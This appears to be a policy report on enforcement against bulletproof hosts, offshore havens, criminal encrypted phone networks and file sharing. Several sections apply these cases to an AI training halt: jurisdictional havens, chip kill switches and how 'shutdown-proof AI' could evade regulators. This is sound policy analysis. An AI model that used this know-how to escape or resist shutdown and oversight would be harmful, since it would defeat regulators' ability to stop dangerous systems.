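Noroozian and colleagues looked for chokepoints, meaning suppliers that MaxiDed depended on and couldn't easily replace. Just 15 hosting companies supplied half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, but its merchants could have switched to hundreds of others, and the two biggest merchants had only five of those 15 companies in common.

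Those two merchants would have been much better targets, since they listed 89% of the packages that allowed abuse and made 70% of the sales, but nobody outside could see them. In the researchers' sample of servers at 22 reputable hosting companies, public records showed that somebody other than the hosting company controlled the address in only 24% of cases, and none named MaxiDed.

Payments were a chokepoint for a while. MaxiDed accepted 23 methods over the years, but most of its early revenue came through one service, WebMoney, and losing it then would have hurt badly. PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use in 2015, and it gave PayPal up in early 2018. Revenue still grew in 2015 and 2016, as more customers paid in bitcoin. In late 2017 MaxiDed added eight more cryptocurrencies. (Researchers saw a similar switch at a service that sold attacks on websites.)

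Noroozian and colleagues suggest raising the host's costs, because MaxiDed's profit was so small that a 9% increase would have wiped it out. However, its owners might have kept it open at a loss to supply DepFile. If costs rose for every host, they could also all charge more. A gang that extorts millions of dollars would hardly notice another $20 a month, so higher costs would probably deter small-time spammers more than the criminals who do the most damage.

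Police eventually took down the whole platform and arrested two men. The operation required cooperation between two countries and a wiretap that had run for over two years, so it would be hard to repeat for every host. It also left the merchants free to sell through somebody else.

### Sanctions, seizures and new names

Since 2025 several governments have imposed sanctions on bulletproof hosts, though sanctions don't turn off servers by themselves. In February 2025 the US, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host whose customers included the LockBit gang, which locks victims' files and demands a ransom. The UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network* also named a British front company. Two days later, Dutch police announced that they had taken 127 of Zservers' servers offline in Amsterdam. SecurityWeek reports that their investigation had begun a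 year earlier.

The US sanctioned Aeza, a host in St Petersburg, on July 1, 2025. Aeza then tried to rebrand and hide its connections, according to Cyberwarzone's *Sanctions Hit Russia’s Bulletproof Hosting Provider*. In November the US and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that they described as a front for Aeza. Britain did not sanction Aeza itself until that same day, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). A target that loses access to one country can use a gap of several months like this to set up in another.

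Hosting companies sometimes move their assets before sanctions take effect. In May 2025 the EU sanctioned PQHosting, a company linked to Stark Industries, a network that pro-Russian attackers often used. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news had leaked almost two weeks earlier, and in that time the network's assets passed to a Dutch company. The newspaper de Volkskrant found that pro-Russian attackers used the networks of the Dutch company and its internet provider more than any others against Danish government bodies in one week of November 2025. The internet provider says it has found no sign of this.

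In May 2026, a year after the sanctions, Dutch investigators arrested the two companies' co-owners and seized more than 800 servers. They accuse the men of breaking sanctions law. One of the men denies this and says the hardware changed hands before the sanctions and not to evade them. Customers received a message saying their data was permanently lost, a much greater loss than they would suffer if a host changed its name. The sanctions gave the Dutch authorities an offence to charge, but they could seize the servers only because the machines were in the Netherlands.

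In October 2026 the FBI seized the web address of Virtualine, a bulletproof host. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit payments to such hosts that researchers tracked this year. Losing its web address stops a host from selling through that site, but its servers can keep running. It is too early to say how many customers have left.

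### Protection from a government

Media Land, another Russian host, lost its best protection when it got into trouble in Russia. Its head, Alexander Volosovik, used the name "yalishanda" on criminal forums. The security company Intel 471 had known his identity since 2017, and a US grand jury secretly indicted him in 2024. The US, Britain and Australia sanctioned him and his company in November 2025. The yalishanda service still kept running until late April 2026, when a customer complained on a forum that it had been down for days.

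Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) traced the likely cause to a Moscow court's decision to put Volosovik under house arrest. The case concerned illegal payment instruments and fraud, and the report mentions no charge over hosting. The Russian court could detain Volosovik, who ran the hosting business, although foreign governments had far more information about it.

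Similarly, Russian police had arrested two of Aeza's leaders for hosting BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Aeza had also hosted software that stole data from American defence companies, but the Russian police did not act on that. Goncharov found that some hosts forbid customers to attack the country where the host operates, and that some governments sponsor or control hosts.

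A tolerant government seems to protect a host better than clever technology does. Hosts that own their data centres and networks are the easiest to identify, and Arnold reports that they remain active mainly where police action is less effective, above all in Russia. Where the police do act, hosts need chains of companies and rented servers to survive. If technology mattered most, the simple, conspicuous hosts should have disappeared everywhere.

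A tolerant government protects the people and machines on its territory from arrest and seizure, but it can't make other countries' companies serve them. McColo's operators lived in Moscow, but foreign carriers could disconnect it because its machines were in California. The Russian Business Network stayed in St Petersburg and still went offline once its upstream providers dropped it.

The US government had difficulty stopping the Russian hosts, but a Russian court could do it easily. An AI data centre in a country that refused to join a halt would have the same protection, and wouldn't need to hide. It might even be less exposed to disconnection than a spam host, since people inside the country could use its AI without any foreign carrier. However, the country's government could shut it down at any time for its own reasons, which is a serious risk for a private company that moves there to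 escape rules elsewhere.

### After the operator disappears

Most of the sites on yalishanda's service stayed online after he lost control of it. Intel 471 tracked 2,240 of his customers' web addresses that were active before the collapse, and 1,439 of them were still active in June. Of these, 1,156 still ran through machines that Intel 471 had linked to yalishanda. That is 52% of the original addresses. Intel 471 says about 80% remained operational, but its figure is a share of only the addresses still active in June. Some of the addresses that went inactive would have disappeared anyway, because scam sites rarely last long, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

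Arresting the operator did not turn off the machines. Someone else may have been running the service, or the machines may have kept running with no one in charge. Some customers left for large legitimate companies such as Cloudflare, where they were more likely to be detected. One of yalishanda's former resellers opened a replacement that promised better reliability at the same price.

Intel 471 thinks arrests and sanctions have divided the market among more and smaller hosts without reducing demand much. It expects established hosts to become more private and accept customers only by referral, which would make them harder to find but also limit their sales. The newcomers are less experienced and may be easier for police to map. Arnold also thinks a lasting decline in the trade is unlikely. After almost two decades of takedowns, a criminal can still rent a server, though probably from a smaller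 and less reliable host than yalishanda was.

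## What happened to services that moved offshore to escape the law?

Most bulletproof hosts now hide among ordinary companies. Other businesses have tried to escape the law openly by moving to places where the authorities they feared had no power. A server company, a group of pop radio stations and the online poker industry all did this. Their results varied widely, depending mostly on where their money came from and whether the new jurisdiction gained enough to protect them.

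### A data haven on a gun platform

Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the English coast and about 120 feet long. Roy Bates, a former pirate broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. In 2000, a group of American entrepreneurs opened HavenCo there to rent out servers that were supposed to be beyond the reach of any other country's courts. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) reconstructs the company's history from its documents and its founders' later accounts.

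HavenCo banned spam, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. It expected its typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records out of reach of subpoenas, and predicted that revenue could reach $65 million a year by the end of its third year. Its cheapest plan cost $750 a month. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, estimated that HavenCo charged about ten times as much as a comparable host on land. HavenCo attracted about ten customers, mostly gambling sites. If all ten had bought the cheapest plan, they would have paid a total of $90,000 a year.

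Grimmelmann thinks so few people bought HavenCo's service because most potential customers were better off obeying the law or ignoring it. A company with an office in London could move its emails to Sealand, but a British judge could still order the company to produce them. A lawsuit with IBM eventually stopped one HavenCo customer, which sold an unauthorised accelerator for IBM computers. Gambling sites that wanted to take payments in a country usually had to set up a company there, and then tended to rent servers there too. As Lackey put it, "Sovereignty alone has little value without commercial support from banks". Professional criminals could rent ordinary servers with stolen credit cards, and people who shared pirated music could use one another's computers for free.

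No government disconnected HavenCo, but its connection failed anyway. The fibre-optic cable to England wasn't ready on time, and then the company providing service through it went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Attackers who flooded HavenCo with traffic sometimes knocked it offline for days.

Britain could probably have closed HavenCo. In 1987 it had extended its territorial waters from three miles to twelve, which put HavenCo's platform inside them. The founders had told investors that, in the worst case, they would accept British law and run an ordinary hosting company.

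Sealand itself was the bigger problem. HavenCo had promised the Bates family large payments on a schedule that assumed quick profits, which never came. The family also worried about Sealand's reputation. In 2002 the family turned away a customer who wanted to stream films from DVDs, because an adviser feared bad publicity and American pressure on Britain. Lackey complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider. That November, Sealand took over the company under an agreement with Lackey. He says Sealand broke the agreement within days and still owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this account and says he also put a lot into HavenCo and got almost nothing back.

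Lackey could hardly sue Sealand, because a foreign court that could make Sealand pay its debts could also make it obey other orders. Winning would have destroyed the protection from foreign courts that HavenCo was selling. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008. An AI company that moved to a tiny state to avoid regulators would have the same difficulty suing if its host seized its machines.

### Pop music from ships and forts

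Before he settled on Sealand, Roy Bates ran Radio Essex, one of ten unlicensed stations that broadcast to Britain from ships and old sea forts in 1966. They played pop records all day, which the BBC did not. The first big one, Radio Caroline, went on air in March 1964. The National Archives (2017) cites a poll in which more than 6 million of the 19 million adults within range had listened to it in its first three weeks, though the figure comes from a public relations note. Listening was free, and the stations depended on advertising, much of it from well-known brands. Small boats brought their food, fuel and staff from shore.

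The forts were the easiest to close. The government prosecuted their operators under a 1949 law on radio transmitters, arguing that the forts stood in British waters. A sandbank exposed at low tide could count as land when officials drew the boundary, which helped the government's case. *Selling the Sixties* (Chapman, 1992) reports that courts fined Radio Essex and Radio 390 only £100 each, but by the end of July 1967 those two and Radio City had closed.

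The ships were anchored farther out, so Parliament targeted the people on land who kept them running. The UK's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* made it a crime to supply a pirate ship with equipment, food or fuel, repair its transmitter, carry people to it, provide it with records to play, publish its programme times, or advertise on it. The Act treated an advertisement as taking place wherever people could receive the broadcast, so advertisers couldn't argue that everything had happened at sea. The maximum penalty was two years in prison. British citizens who worked on the ships were also committing a crime, even in international waters.

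Chapman writes that the government then spent £17,754 on newspaper notices explaining the Act. It placed them in shipping and electronics papers, and in local papers near the ports the stations used, to reach suppliers rather than listeners.

The five stations other than Caroline's two ships closed between late July and midnight on August 14, when the Act took effect, and nobody had to board a ship. Radio London, the most successful of them, had planned to carry on with foreign advertising. According to *No Man Will Ever Forget Monday August 14th Nineteen Hundred and Sixty-Seven*, a history on an enthusiasts' website, the station's sales company couldn't find enough international advertisers, or British ones willing to break the law. Some American religious groups that had been regular customers of the stations also pulled out. The Evangelical Alliance said it would not get round the law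 by booking programmes through its American offices.

Few of the stations could afford to lose much income. Radio Scotland closed with a loss of £100,000, and even Radio London said it had begun to earn back its investment only in its last few months.

Radio Caroline moved its office to Amsterdam and kept both ships on the air. The Netherlands had no similar law until 1974, so Caroline could still get supplies. But the move didn't bring in new advertisers who wanted to reach British teenagers. Both ships stopped broadcasting on March 3, 1968 because of money problems, less than seven months after the Act took effect.

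The BBC opened its own pop station, Radio 1, on September 30, 1967, and hired several of the pirates' presenters. The other stations had all closed by mid-August, so Radio 1 can't explain why they closed, but it may well have made it harder for Caroline to keep its audience and for anyone else to start again. Legal commercial stations followed in 1973.

The 1967 Act closed the offshore radio industry within weeks, but some people still wanted it. Caroline returned in the 1970s, and Hansard (1985), the official record of Parliament, shows that it and a newer station, Laser 558, were broadcasting from ships registered in Panama in 1985. That year the government hired a vessel to watch them for four months and report supply boats to the police, according to Hansard (1986). Laser stopped in November because of generator trouble, but Caroline was still broadcasting 18 years after the Act.

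### Poker for Americans

HavenCo's gambling customers were a small part of the offshore gambling business. In the early 2000s, companies in places such as Antigua, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man ran online casinos and poker rooms for Americans, whose government considered most online gambling illegal. Players deposited money by card or through an online wallet, and the poker companies took a small cut of each pot.

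American prosecutors couldn't simply close an online gambling company in Gibraltar, so in October 2006 Congress targeted payments to such companies. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept money for illegal online bets, and required regulators to make banks block those payments. PartyGaming, the largest online poker company, was listed on the London Stock Exchange and got about three-quarters of its revenue from Americans. It left the US market, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. In January 2007, US authorities arrested the two founders of Neteller, an online wallet that many gamblers used, and Neteller soon stopped handling Americans' gambling payments.

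Many of the players moved to other sites. PokerStars and Full Tilt, which were privately owned, kept accepting Americans and became the two biggest poker sites in the world. In April 2011, US prosecutors charged 11 people connected with those two companies and a third, Absolute Poker. They alleged that the companies had fooled banks by disguising deposits as payments to fake online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. The prosecutors also seized the companies' web addresses and froze more than 75 bank accounts. PokerStars and Full Tilt stopped offering Americans games for money within days, four and a half years after Congress passed the ban.

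Players then found that they had little protection. Full Tilt owed its customers about $390 million but had about $60 million in the bank, according to prosecutors. Grimmelmann notes that Absolute Poker's managers had earlier kept denying that anyone was cheating players until the proof was nearly conclusive. A gaming commission on Mohawk territory in Quebec had licensed the site, but it was unclear how closely the commission supervised it.

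It is hard to say how much total gambling fell, because offshore sites don't report to American regulators. The American Gaming Association, which represents licensed casinos and has a reason to emphasise the problem, estimated that Americans spent nearly $3 billion at offshore sites in 2012, the year after the indictments. The prosecutions had removed the leading poker companies, but smaller sites were still taking bets.

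The US then began to legalise online gambling. Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey opened licensed gambling sites in 2013, and PokerStars returned to New Jersey with a licence in 2016. Most states have legalised sports betting since a Supreme Court ruling in 2018. Legalisation gave companies a good reason to come back onshore, but it didn't eliminate their illegal competitors. The same association estimated in 2022 that Americans still bet about $64 billion a year on sports with illegal bookmakers and websites. Offshore sites don't pay American gambling taxes and can accept customers whom licensed sites turn away, so some will probably survive.

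Antigua did far more for its gambling companies than Sealand did for HavenCo. It complained to the World Trade Organization that the US was discriminating against them, and won in 2005. Arbitrators later allowed Antigua to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property, but it still couldn't make American banks process the companies' payments.

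### Money and ships that move on paper

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) expects companies to escape AI regulation much as rich people escape taxes. Nussbaum suggests that if a firm wanted to use AI to produce election misinformation, which its own country forbids, a holding company in Bermuda could license a model from Ireland, buy data from a country with weak privacy laws, rent a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to Guernsey. Investigators would need help from authorities in all these places, who might each have their own reasons to be slow.

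The best evidence for this view is that tax havens and flags of convenience have lasted so long. A flag of convenience is a ship's registration in a country chosen for its light rules and low taxes. Nussbaum points out that shipowners have done this on a global scale even though ships are huge and easy to track. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register close to half of the world's shipping capacity. Nussbaum argues that regulators will find software even harder to control than ships.

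In 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they agreed to share information about bank accounts, and the havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year. Each treaty covered only the haven and one other country. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) used data on deposits in each haven by the depositor's country of residence, and found that a treaty between, say, France and Switzerland cut French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. Most of that money moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country instead of returning home, so the havens that cooperated least gained the most.

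This kind of displacement would badly damage an AI halt. If every country but one agreed to stop training large models, companies that wanted to continue could move to the one that hadn't.

Later reforms worked better. The 2009 treaties required a haven to share information only when another government asked about a particular taxpayer, usually one it already suspected. From 2017, around 100 countries began sending one another account information automatically. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore tax evasion fell by about two-thirds in less than ten years. Cooperation on that scale can overcome a good deal of displacement, but it came only after decades of failure.

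A haven for AI also differs from these havens because it would have to house the computers that run the model. A bank deposit is an entry in a computer record, and a shipowner can change flags by filling in forms while the ship sails the same routes. Nussbaum's misinformation firm could hide its owners and profits in Bermuda and Guernsey, but the model would run in a building in Brazil, and the Brazilian government could close that building. The chain of companies would protect the firm much better against fines and lawsuits than against a halt.

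Paper havens also depend on other countries' tolerance. A Liberian-registered ship is useful because ports worldwide let it in, and inspectors in those ports can detain it if it is unsafe. Large countries often tolerate havens because some of their own citizens profit from them. As Nussbaum notes, American states such as Delaware and South Dakota compete for the same kind of business. Governments that seriously feared an AI catastrophe would presumably be less tolerant of havens for AI.

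The comparison with finance fits finished models better than it fits training. Anyone can send a file of weights abroad as easily as money, and Nussbaum expects models to become smaller and spread to less careful organisations. Someone who needs only a few servers could move from country to country much as MaxiDed's customers did. A training run that needs thousands of chips is harder to move, and putting the chips on a ship or in orbit would add further problems.

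### What an AI haven would need

A country with cheap electricity could refuse to join a halt and invite AI companies in. Unlike Sealand, it would have courts, police and power stations. It could also earn a lot from taxes and electricity sales, which would give it a reason to keep its promises to the companies. Panama has a similar reason to keep its promises to shipowners, and Nussbaum observes that small countries with permissive shipping rules benefit extensively from them. Sealand, by contrast, had little to lose when it took over a company that wasn't paying.

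Other states could respond as Britain did in 1967, by banning their own citizens and firms from buying the haven's AI services, supplying its data centres or working in them. This would hurt any company there that relied on foreign customers. Advertisers abandoned the pirate stations within weeks because they were respectable firms whose names were broadcast on air. A company that secretly used a banned AI model would be harder to detect, so enforcement might be slow, as it was against the poker sites.

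Banning people from buying a developer's services would do little if the developer didn't need customers. A government might want a powerful model for its own military, and a rich company might keep training at a loss in the hope of a breakthrough. Other states could still refuse to sell them chips. Britain could put up with Radio Caroline for years because one illegal pop station did very little harm, but even one developer training a dangerous model would be much harder to tolerate.

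## Why did the market for police-proof phones collapse again and again?

Some companies sold phones whose messages police supposedly couldn't read, mainly to criminals. They were selling secrecy, whereas pirate radio stations and offshore poker rooms did business in public and relied on being out of reach. Between 2018 and 2024, police closed six of the best-known phone services: Phantom Secure, EncroChat, Sky ECC, Anom, Ghost and Matrix. Police had been reading customers' messages on all of them except Phantom Secure for at least several weeks before closing them.

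### One network after another

Vincent Ramos registered Phantom Secure in Canada in 2008. Vice's *The Network* reports that the business began as a lawful privacy company and that Ramos knowingly served criminals as competition grew. According to *Phantom Secure*, a case summary from the United Nations drugs and crime office, Ramos advertised the company's modified BlackBerry phones as impervious to decryption, wiretaps and legal demands for records. The security company Sophos notes that new clients needed a trusted subscriber to vouch for them.

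Phantom kept its servers in Panama and Hong Kong, disguised their location and remotely erased phones that police had seized, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Encrypted Communications Company Pleads Guilty to Operating a Criminal Enterprise* (2018). The FBI tried to plant a backdoor, or hidden way in, according to Vice's *Vincent Ramos*. In March 2018 it arrested Ramos, Phantom's CEO, and closed the network. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to Times of San Diego's *CEO Sentenced to 9 Years for Providing Encrypted Cell Phones* (2019).

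French police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against gangs. They discovered that it ran through servers in France. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reports in *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) that the police eventually installed a "technical device" that got around the encryption and gave them users' messages. Eurojust and its police counterpart, Europol (2020), say the interception ended on June 13, 2020, when the company noticed it.

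Many of EncroChat's customers then switched to Sky ECC, a Canadian service. *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026), from the Dutch crime news site Crimesite, reports that French police had already been intercepting messages at Sky's servers in Roubaix, France, since June 2019. Police couldn't read the messages until Dutch specialists found a way to decrypt them, and from February 2021 they could read them live. By the time police acted on March 9, they were monitoring about 70,000 users, according to Eurojust's *New major interventions to block encrypted communications of criminal networks* (2021).

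Some of Sky's customers moved to Anom, which belonged to the FBI.

### The FBI's phone company

After closing Phantom Secure, the FBI recruited one of its employees as an informant and used that person to front a new company, Anom. Anom's phones encrypted messages, but the FBI held the codes. According to *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance*, a server in an EU country received a copy of every message. Software there decrypted the copies, encrypted them again and passed them on to the FBI a few days later.

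The difficult part was getting criminals to trust a new brand. According to American University's *Operation Trojan Shield*, the FBI manipulated well-known criminals into promoting the phones. The phones then spread by word of mouth, as Corder, Perry and Spagat reported for the Associated Press. Closing a rival, Sky, also helped, and Security Magazine's *US and Australian law enforcement hack into app* describes the movement of Sky's customers to Anom as a deliberate part of the operation.

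By June 2021, agents had catalogued more than 27 million messages and acted on more than 150 threats to people's lives, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*. Prosecutors chose to reveal that the FBI owned Anom because they wanted to "shatter any confidence" in the whole industry. If customers can't tell a real service from one run by police, exposing a single fake makes every service less attractive.

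The next two services were smaller. Ghost's administrator regularly sent software updates to its phones, and Australian police altered the updates to infect the phones and expose their contents, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP Operation Kraken charges alleged head of global organised crime app*. Eight other countries joined the investigation or the arrests. Eurojust's *51 arrests in wide-scale operation to take down encrypted communication platform* (2024) reports that Ghost's servers, administrators and money were spread over five countries.

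Matrix, unrelated to the open messaging protocol of the same name, accepted customers by invitation only and ran on more than 40 servers. Its founders considered it more secure than its predecessors. French and Dutch police read its messages for three months before closing it in December 2024, according to Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* (2024).

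### Prices, users and arrests

The table combines the official figures with prices and user numbers from press reports, including Courthouse News on Anom, heise online's *International investigators take criminal communication platform Ghost offline* and Help Net Security's *Police takes down Matrix encrypted chat service used by criminals*. Sky ECC's early results come from the US Drug Enforcement Administration's announcement *Sky Global Executive and Associate Indicted for Providing Encrypted Communication Devices* (2021). Neither that announcement nor Eurojust's gives a price for Sky ECC.

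| Service and closure | Price | Users | Arrests | Seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure, March 2018 | $2,000–3,000 for six months | At least 7,000 phones in use | Chief executive; four others charged but at large in October 2018 | $80 million forfeiture order |
| EncroChat, June 2020 | About €1,000 for the phone and €1,500 for six months | Over 60,000 | 6,558 by June 2023 | Nearly €900 million; 103.5 tonnes of cocaine |
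| Sky ECC, March 2021 | Not announced | About 170,000 | Hundreds in the first days | Thousands of kilograms of cocaine and methamphetamine; millions of euros |
| Anom, June 2021 | About $1,700 for six months | Over 12,000 phones sold | 800 | Over $48 million; more than 8 tons of cocaine |
| Ghost, September 2024 | A$2,350 for the phone and six months | Several thousand | 51 in the first days | Over €1 million in cash |
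| Matrix, December 2024 | €1,300–1,600 for the phone and six months | Over 8,000 accounts | 3 in the first days | €145,000 in cash; €500,000 in cryptocurrency; a €15 million villa frozen |

The arrest figures aren't comparable, because EncroChat's figure covers three years of follow-up cases and most of the others cover a few days. Old messages keep leading to arrests for a long time. In April 2025, police used data from Sky and Anom in an operation that led to 232 arrests and €300 million of seizures, according to AML Intelligence's *230 arrested, €300M seized as encrypted app data reveals gangsters* (2025). In July 2026, Eurojust launched a project to coordinate Sky investigations in the Western Balkans (Eurojust, 2026).

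New sellers kept appearing because the potential revenue was large. If EncroChat's 60,000 users had all subscribed for a full year, they would have paid €180 million. By comparison, MaxiDed, a bulletproof hosting reseller, took in $3.4 million over more than seven years.

The later services were cheaper as well as smaller. EncroChat charged new customers about €2,500 for a phone and the first six months of service, while Ghost charged €1,430, by DW's conversion. Customers may have been less willing to pay after so many failures, though cheaper hardware and free apps could also explain the lower prices. Ghost's customers also seem to have used their phones very little. The few thousand users exchanged about a thousand messages a day in total, whereas Sky's users averaged about 18 each.

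### A promise that customers couldn't check

A smuggler can check that a phone sends messages, but not whether anyone else is reading them. A service that police have infiltrated works like one they haven't, and police have good reason to keep it working normally while they gather evidence.

A good track record is therefore only weak evidence that a service is secure. Suppose a smuggler thinks there is a 20% chance that police are reading a service's messages, and a 90% chance that, if they are, they would keep it secret for a year. After a year without trouble, the smuggler should still think there is about an 18% chance that police are reading the messages.

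Customers relied on reputation instead. The referrals that Phantom and Matrix required helped keep undercover officers out, but a new customer learned nothing about the technology from them, because the friend who vouched for it couldn't check it either. Warnings weren't much use. Andrew Young, a former lead prosecutor in the Anom case, told American University that companies in this trade routinely hacked and discredited one another. A customer who heard that a phone was unsafe might therefore reasonably have blamed a competitor.

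Customers also had to use the same few brands, because each service was a closed network and a phone was useful only if its owner's suppliers and buyers were on the same network. This made a single successful intrusion extremely valuable to police and made the biggest networks the best targets.

The companies kept control of every phone they sold, which let them erase phones remotely and update their software. Customers wanted these features, but Ghost's updates gave Australian police a way into its phones.

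### Sellers who became defendants

Prosecutors could also charge the people who sold the phones. Ramos pleaded guilty to racketeering conspiracy, which under American law covers people who help run a criminal enterprise even if they never handle drugs. Prosecutors called it the first US conviction of a top executive for providing criminals with encrypted infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Encrypted Phone CEO Imprisoned, Owes $80 Million in Drug Scheme* (2019). Ramos had admitted knowing who the phones were for and erasing ones that police had seized, so the conviction doesn't make selling encryption a crime.

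After the arrest, some people in the trade tried to push criminals out, according to Vice's *Phantom Secure*. Prosecutors allege that Sky instead adopted an "ask nothing/do nothing" policy so that it could deny knowing what its customers did. A US grand jury still indicted its chief executive, Jean-François Eap, in March 2021. Days earlier, Sky had vehemently denied being a preferred choice for criminals, according to Vice's *U.S. Indicts CEO of Encrypted Phone Firm ‘Sky’*.

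Anything that sellers did to convince criminals that a phone was meant for them could also convince a jury. Distributors of Anom, which was the FBI's own product, allegedly described it as "designed by criminals for criminals". The U.S. Department of Justice later announced that all eight distributors who were extradited had pleaded guilty to racketeering charges.

### Where the customers went

No large successor to Sky appeared. Eurojust reported in December 2024 that criminals had turned to various less established or custom-built tools, which made the market more fragmented and harder to police. They also use "legitimate" encrypted messaging services, according to Euronews (2024).

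Nobody seems to have measured how many users switched to ordinary apps, but these have advantages. Signal, for example, is free, outside experts can inspect its code, and having it on a phone isn't suspicious. Prosecutors would also struggle to show that its makers set out to serve drug traffickers. Police can still read messages by seizing an unlocked phone or persuading someone in the conversation to cooperate, but they can't expect to catch thousands of traffickers by breaking into one small company.

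### Disputes over the evidence

Many defendants have argued that courts shouldn't use the messages, but in Germany they have mostly lost. The constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2024), declined to hear a complaint about EncroChat evidence, and in 2025 it and the Federal Court of Justice both accepted evidence from Anom. Neither court knew which EU country had hosted the server or what that country's court had authorised, but both presumed that foreign authorities had acted lawfully unless there was solid evidence otherwise. Althaus and Samek (2025), in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat*, argue that press disclosures have since put that presumption in doubt. A German newspaper says it has seen the secret court order and correspondence between FBI agents and Lithuanian police.

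Other courts were less settled in 2026. In October, Austria's constitutional court allowed evidence from Sky even though the way French authorities cracked it would have been illegal in Austria, according to heise online's *Österreich* (2026). A defence lawyer's press release, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026), emphasises the court's condition that collecting the messages must not have violated fundamental rights. Austria's supreme court must now decide whether the collection did.

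The next day, a court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded Sky messages because the defendants could not challenge the French operation in either country. It acquitted them on every charge that rested only on the messages, according to *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026) by Joint Defense Team, a group of defence lawyers. The judgment isn't final.

The EU's Court of Justice is considering the same gap. France, Sweden and the Czech Republic told it that France doesn't have to offer foreign defendants a remedy, while Estonia and the European Commission disagreed, according to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026). On December 5, Crimesite reported that Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, thinks defendants should in principle be able to contest the interception in France, but doesn't think courts must automatically exclude the messages in the meantime. The court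 often follows such advice but has yet to rule. A ruling for the defendants could lead to more challenges and perhaps overturn some convictions, but it wouldn't restore Sky's service.

### Lessons for sellers of shutdown-proof AI

Buyers of shutdown-proof AI can test more than the smugglers could. A ministry can disconnect its server from the internet for a month and see whether the model still works. It would have much more trouble finding a remote kill switch hidden in a chip or software update. It also can't test a cloud company's promise to resist a government order until the order comes. The ministry has to rely on the seller's reputation in both cases, as EncroChat's customers did.

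Anyone who rents computing time from strangers is in a weaker position. If governments banned a model, police could set up an anonymous service that offered it, attract users as other services closed, and switch it off when they chose. The FBI ran Anom in much the same way.

A seller's liability would depend on each country's law. In most places it is legal to sell a hospital an AI that a foreign government can't switch off, and the hospital's own government may encourage it. If a country made it a crime to defy a halt, prosecutors there would have useful evidence against a seller who had advertised that its AI would survive the regulator's orders. But a government that refused to join the halt would be unlikely to prosecute its own suppliers.

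The phone cases are a poor guide to how well infiltration would enforce a halt, because police benefited mainly from reading messages. They left EncroChat, Sky and Matrix running to gather more evidence. Officials trying to halt a dangerous AI system would want to stop it immediately, and reading a ministry's conversations with its AI wouldn't help them do that. Most buyers of AI that cannot be shut down are governments and lawful businesses, so there would be few crimes to discover, and spying on them could make governments less willing to cooperate.

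Closing a phone network also stopped its phones from exchanging messages, as happened when EncroChat's servers shut down. But an AI model on the buyer's own machines would keep working even after police had arrested everyone who sold it. Infiltrators could still learn from the seller's records where the machines were or, if the owner kept installing updates, disable them through an altered update.

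## Could anyone stop networks that had no owner?

Police could close EncroChat and Sky because each had a company, servers and staff. An ownerless network has no operator to arrest or order to stop. Record and film companies have fought such networks since 2000, and in 2022 the US government sanctioned one. They rarely made a network impossible to use, but they often shrank it by driving users away.

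### File sharing after Napster

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's machines, but its servers kept the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, and a US court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs out of the index. Napster couldn't filter them all, so it switched the service off in July 2001. About 26 million people had used it that February, but without the index their computers couldn't find one another.

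Napster's successors had no central index. On Gnutella, released in 2000, each computer passed a search on to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. BitTorrent, released a year later, splits a film into small pieces that downloaders exchange. Later versions spread the list of participants across the users' machines.

People still needed a program to join these networks and somewhere to look for files. LimeWire made the most popular program for Gnutella until October 2010, when a US judge ordered the company to disable it. Surveys by the research firm NPD found that LimeWire's share of Americans who downloaded music this way fell from 56% to 32% in one quarter, while the share using FrostWire, a similar program, rose from 10% to 21%. The quarter began almost four weeks before the order, so LimeWire's fall understates the order's effect. The court had shut down a company, but Gnutella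 kept running and many users switched programs.

BitTorrent users mostly found films through websites such as The Pirate Bay. Swedish police seized its servers in 2006, and the site was back online within three days.

Megaupload was an easier target because it stored the files itself. In January 2012, US authorities seized its web addresses and servers, and New Zealand police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared 12 countries and found that digital film sales rose more in countries where Megaupload had been more popular. They estimated that the closure raised three studios' digital revenue by 6.5% to 8.5%. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found no benefit at the box office for most films, though blockbusters seemed to do better.

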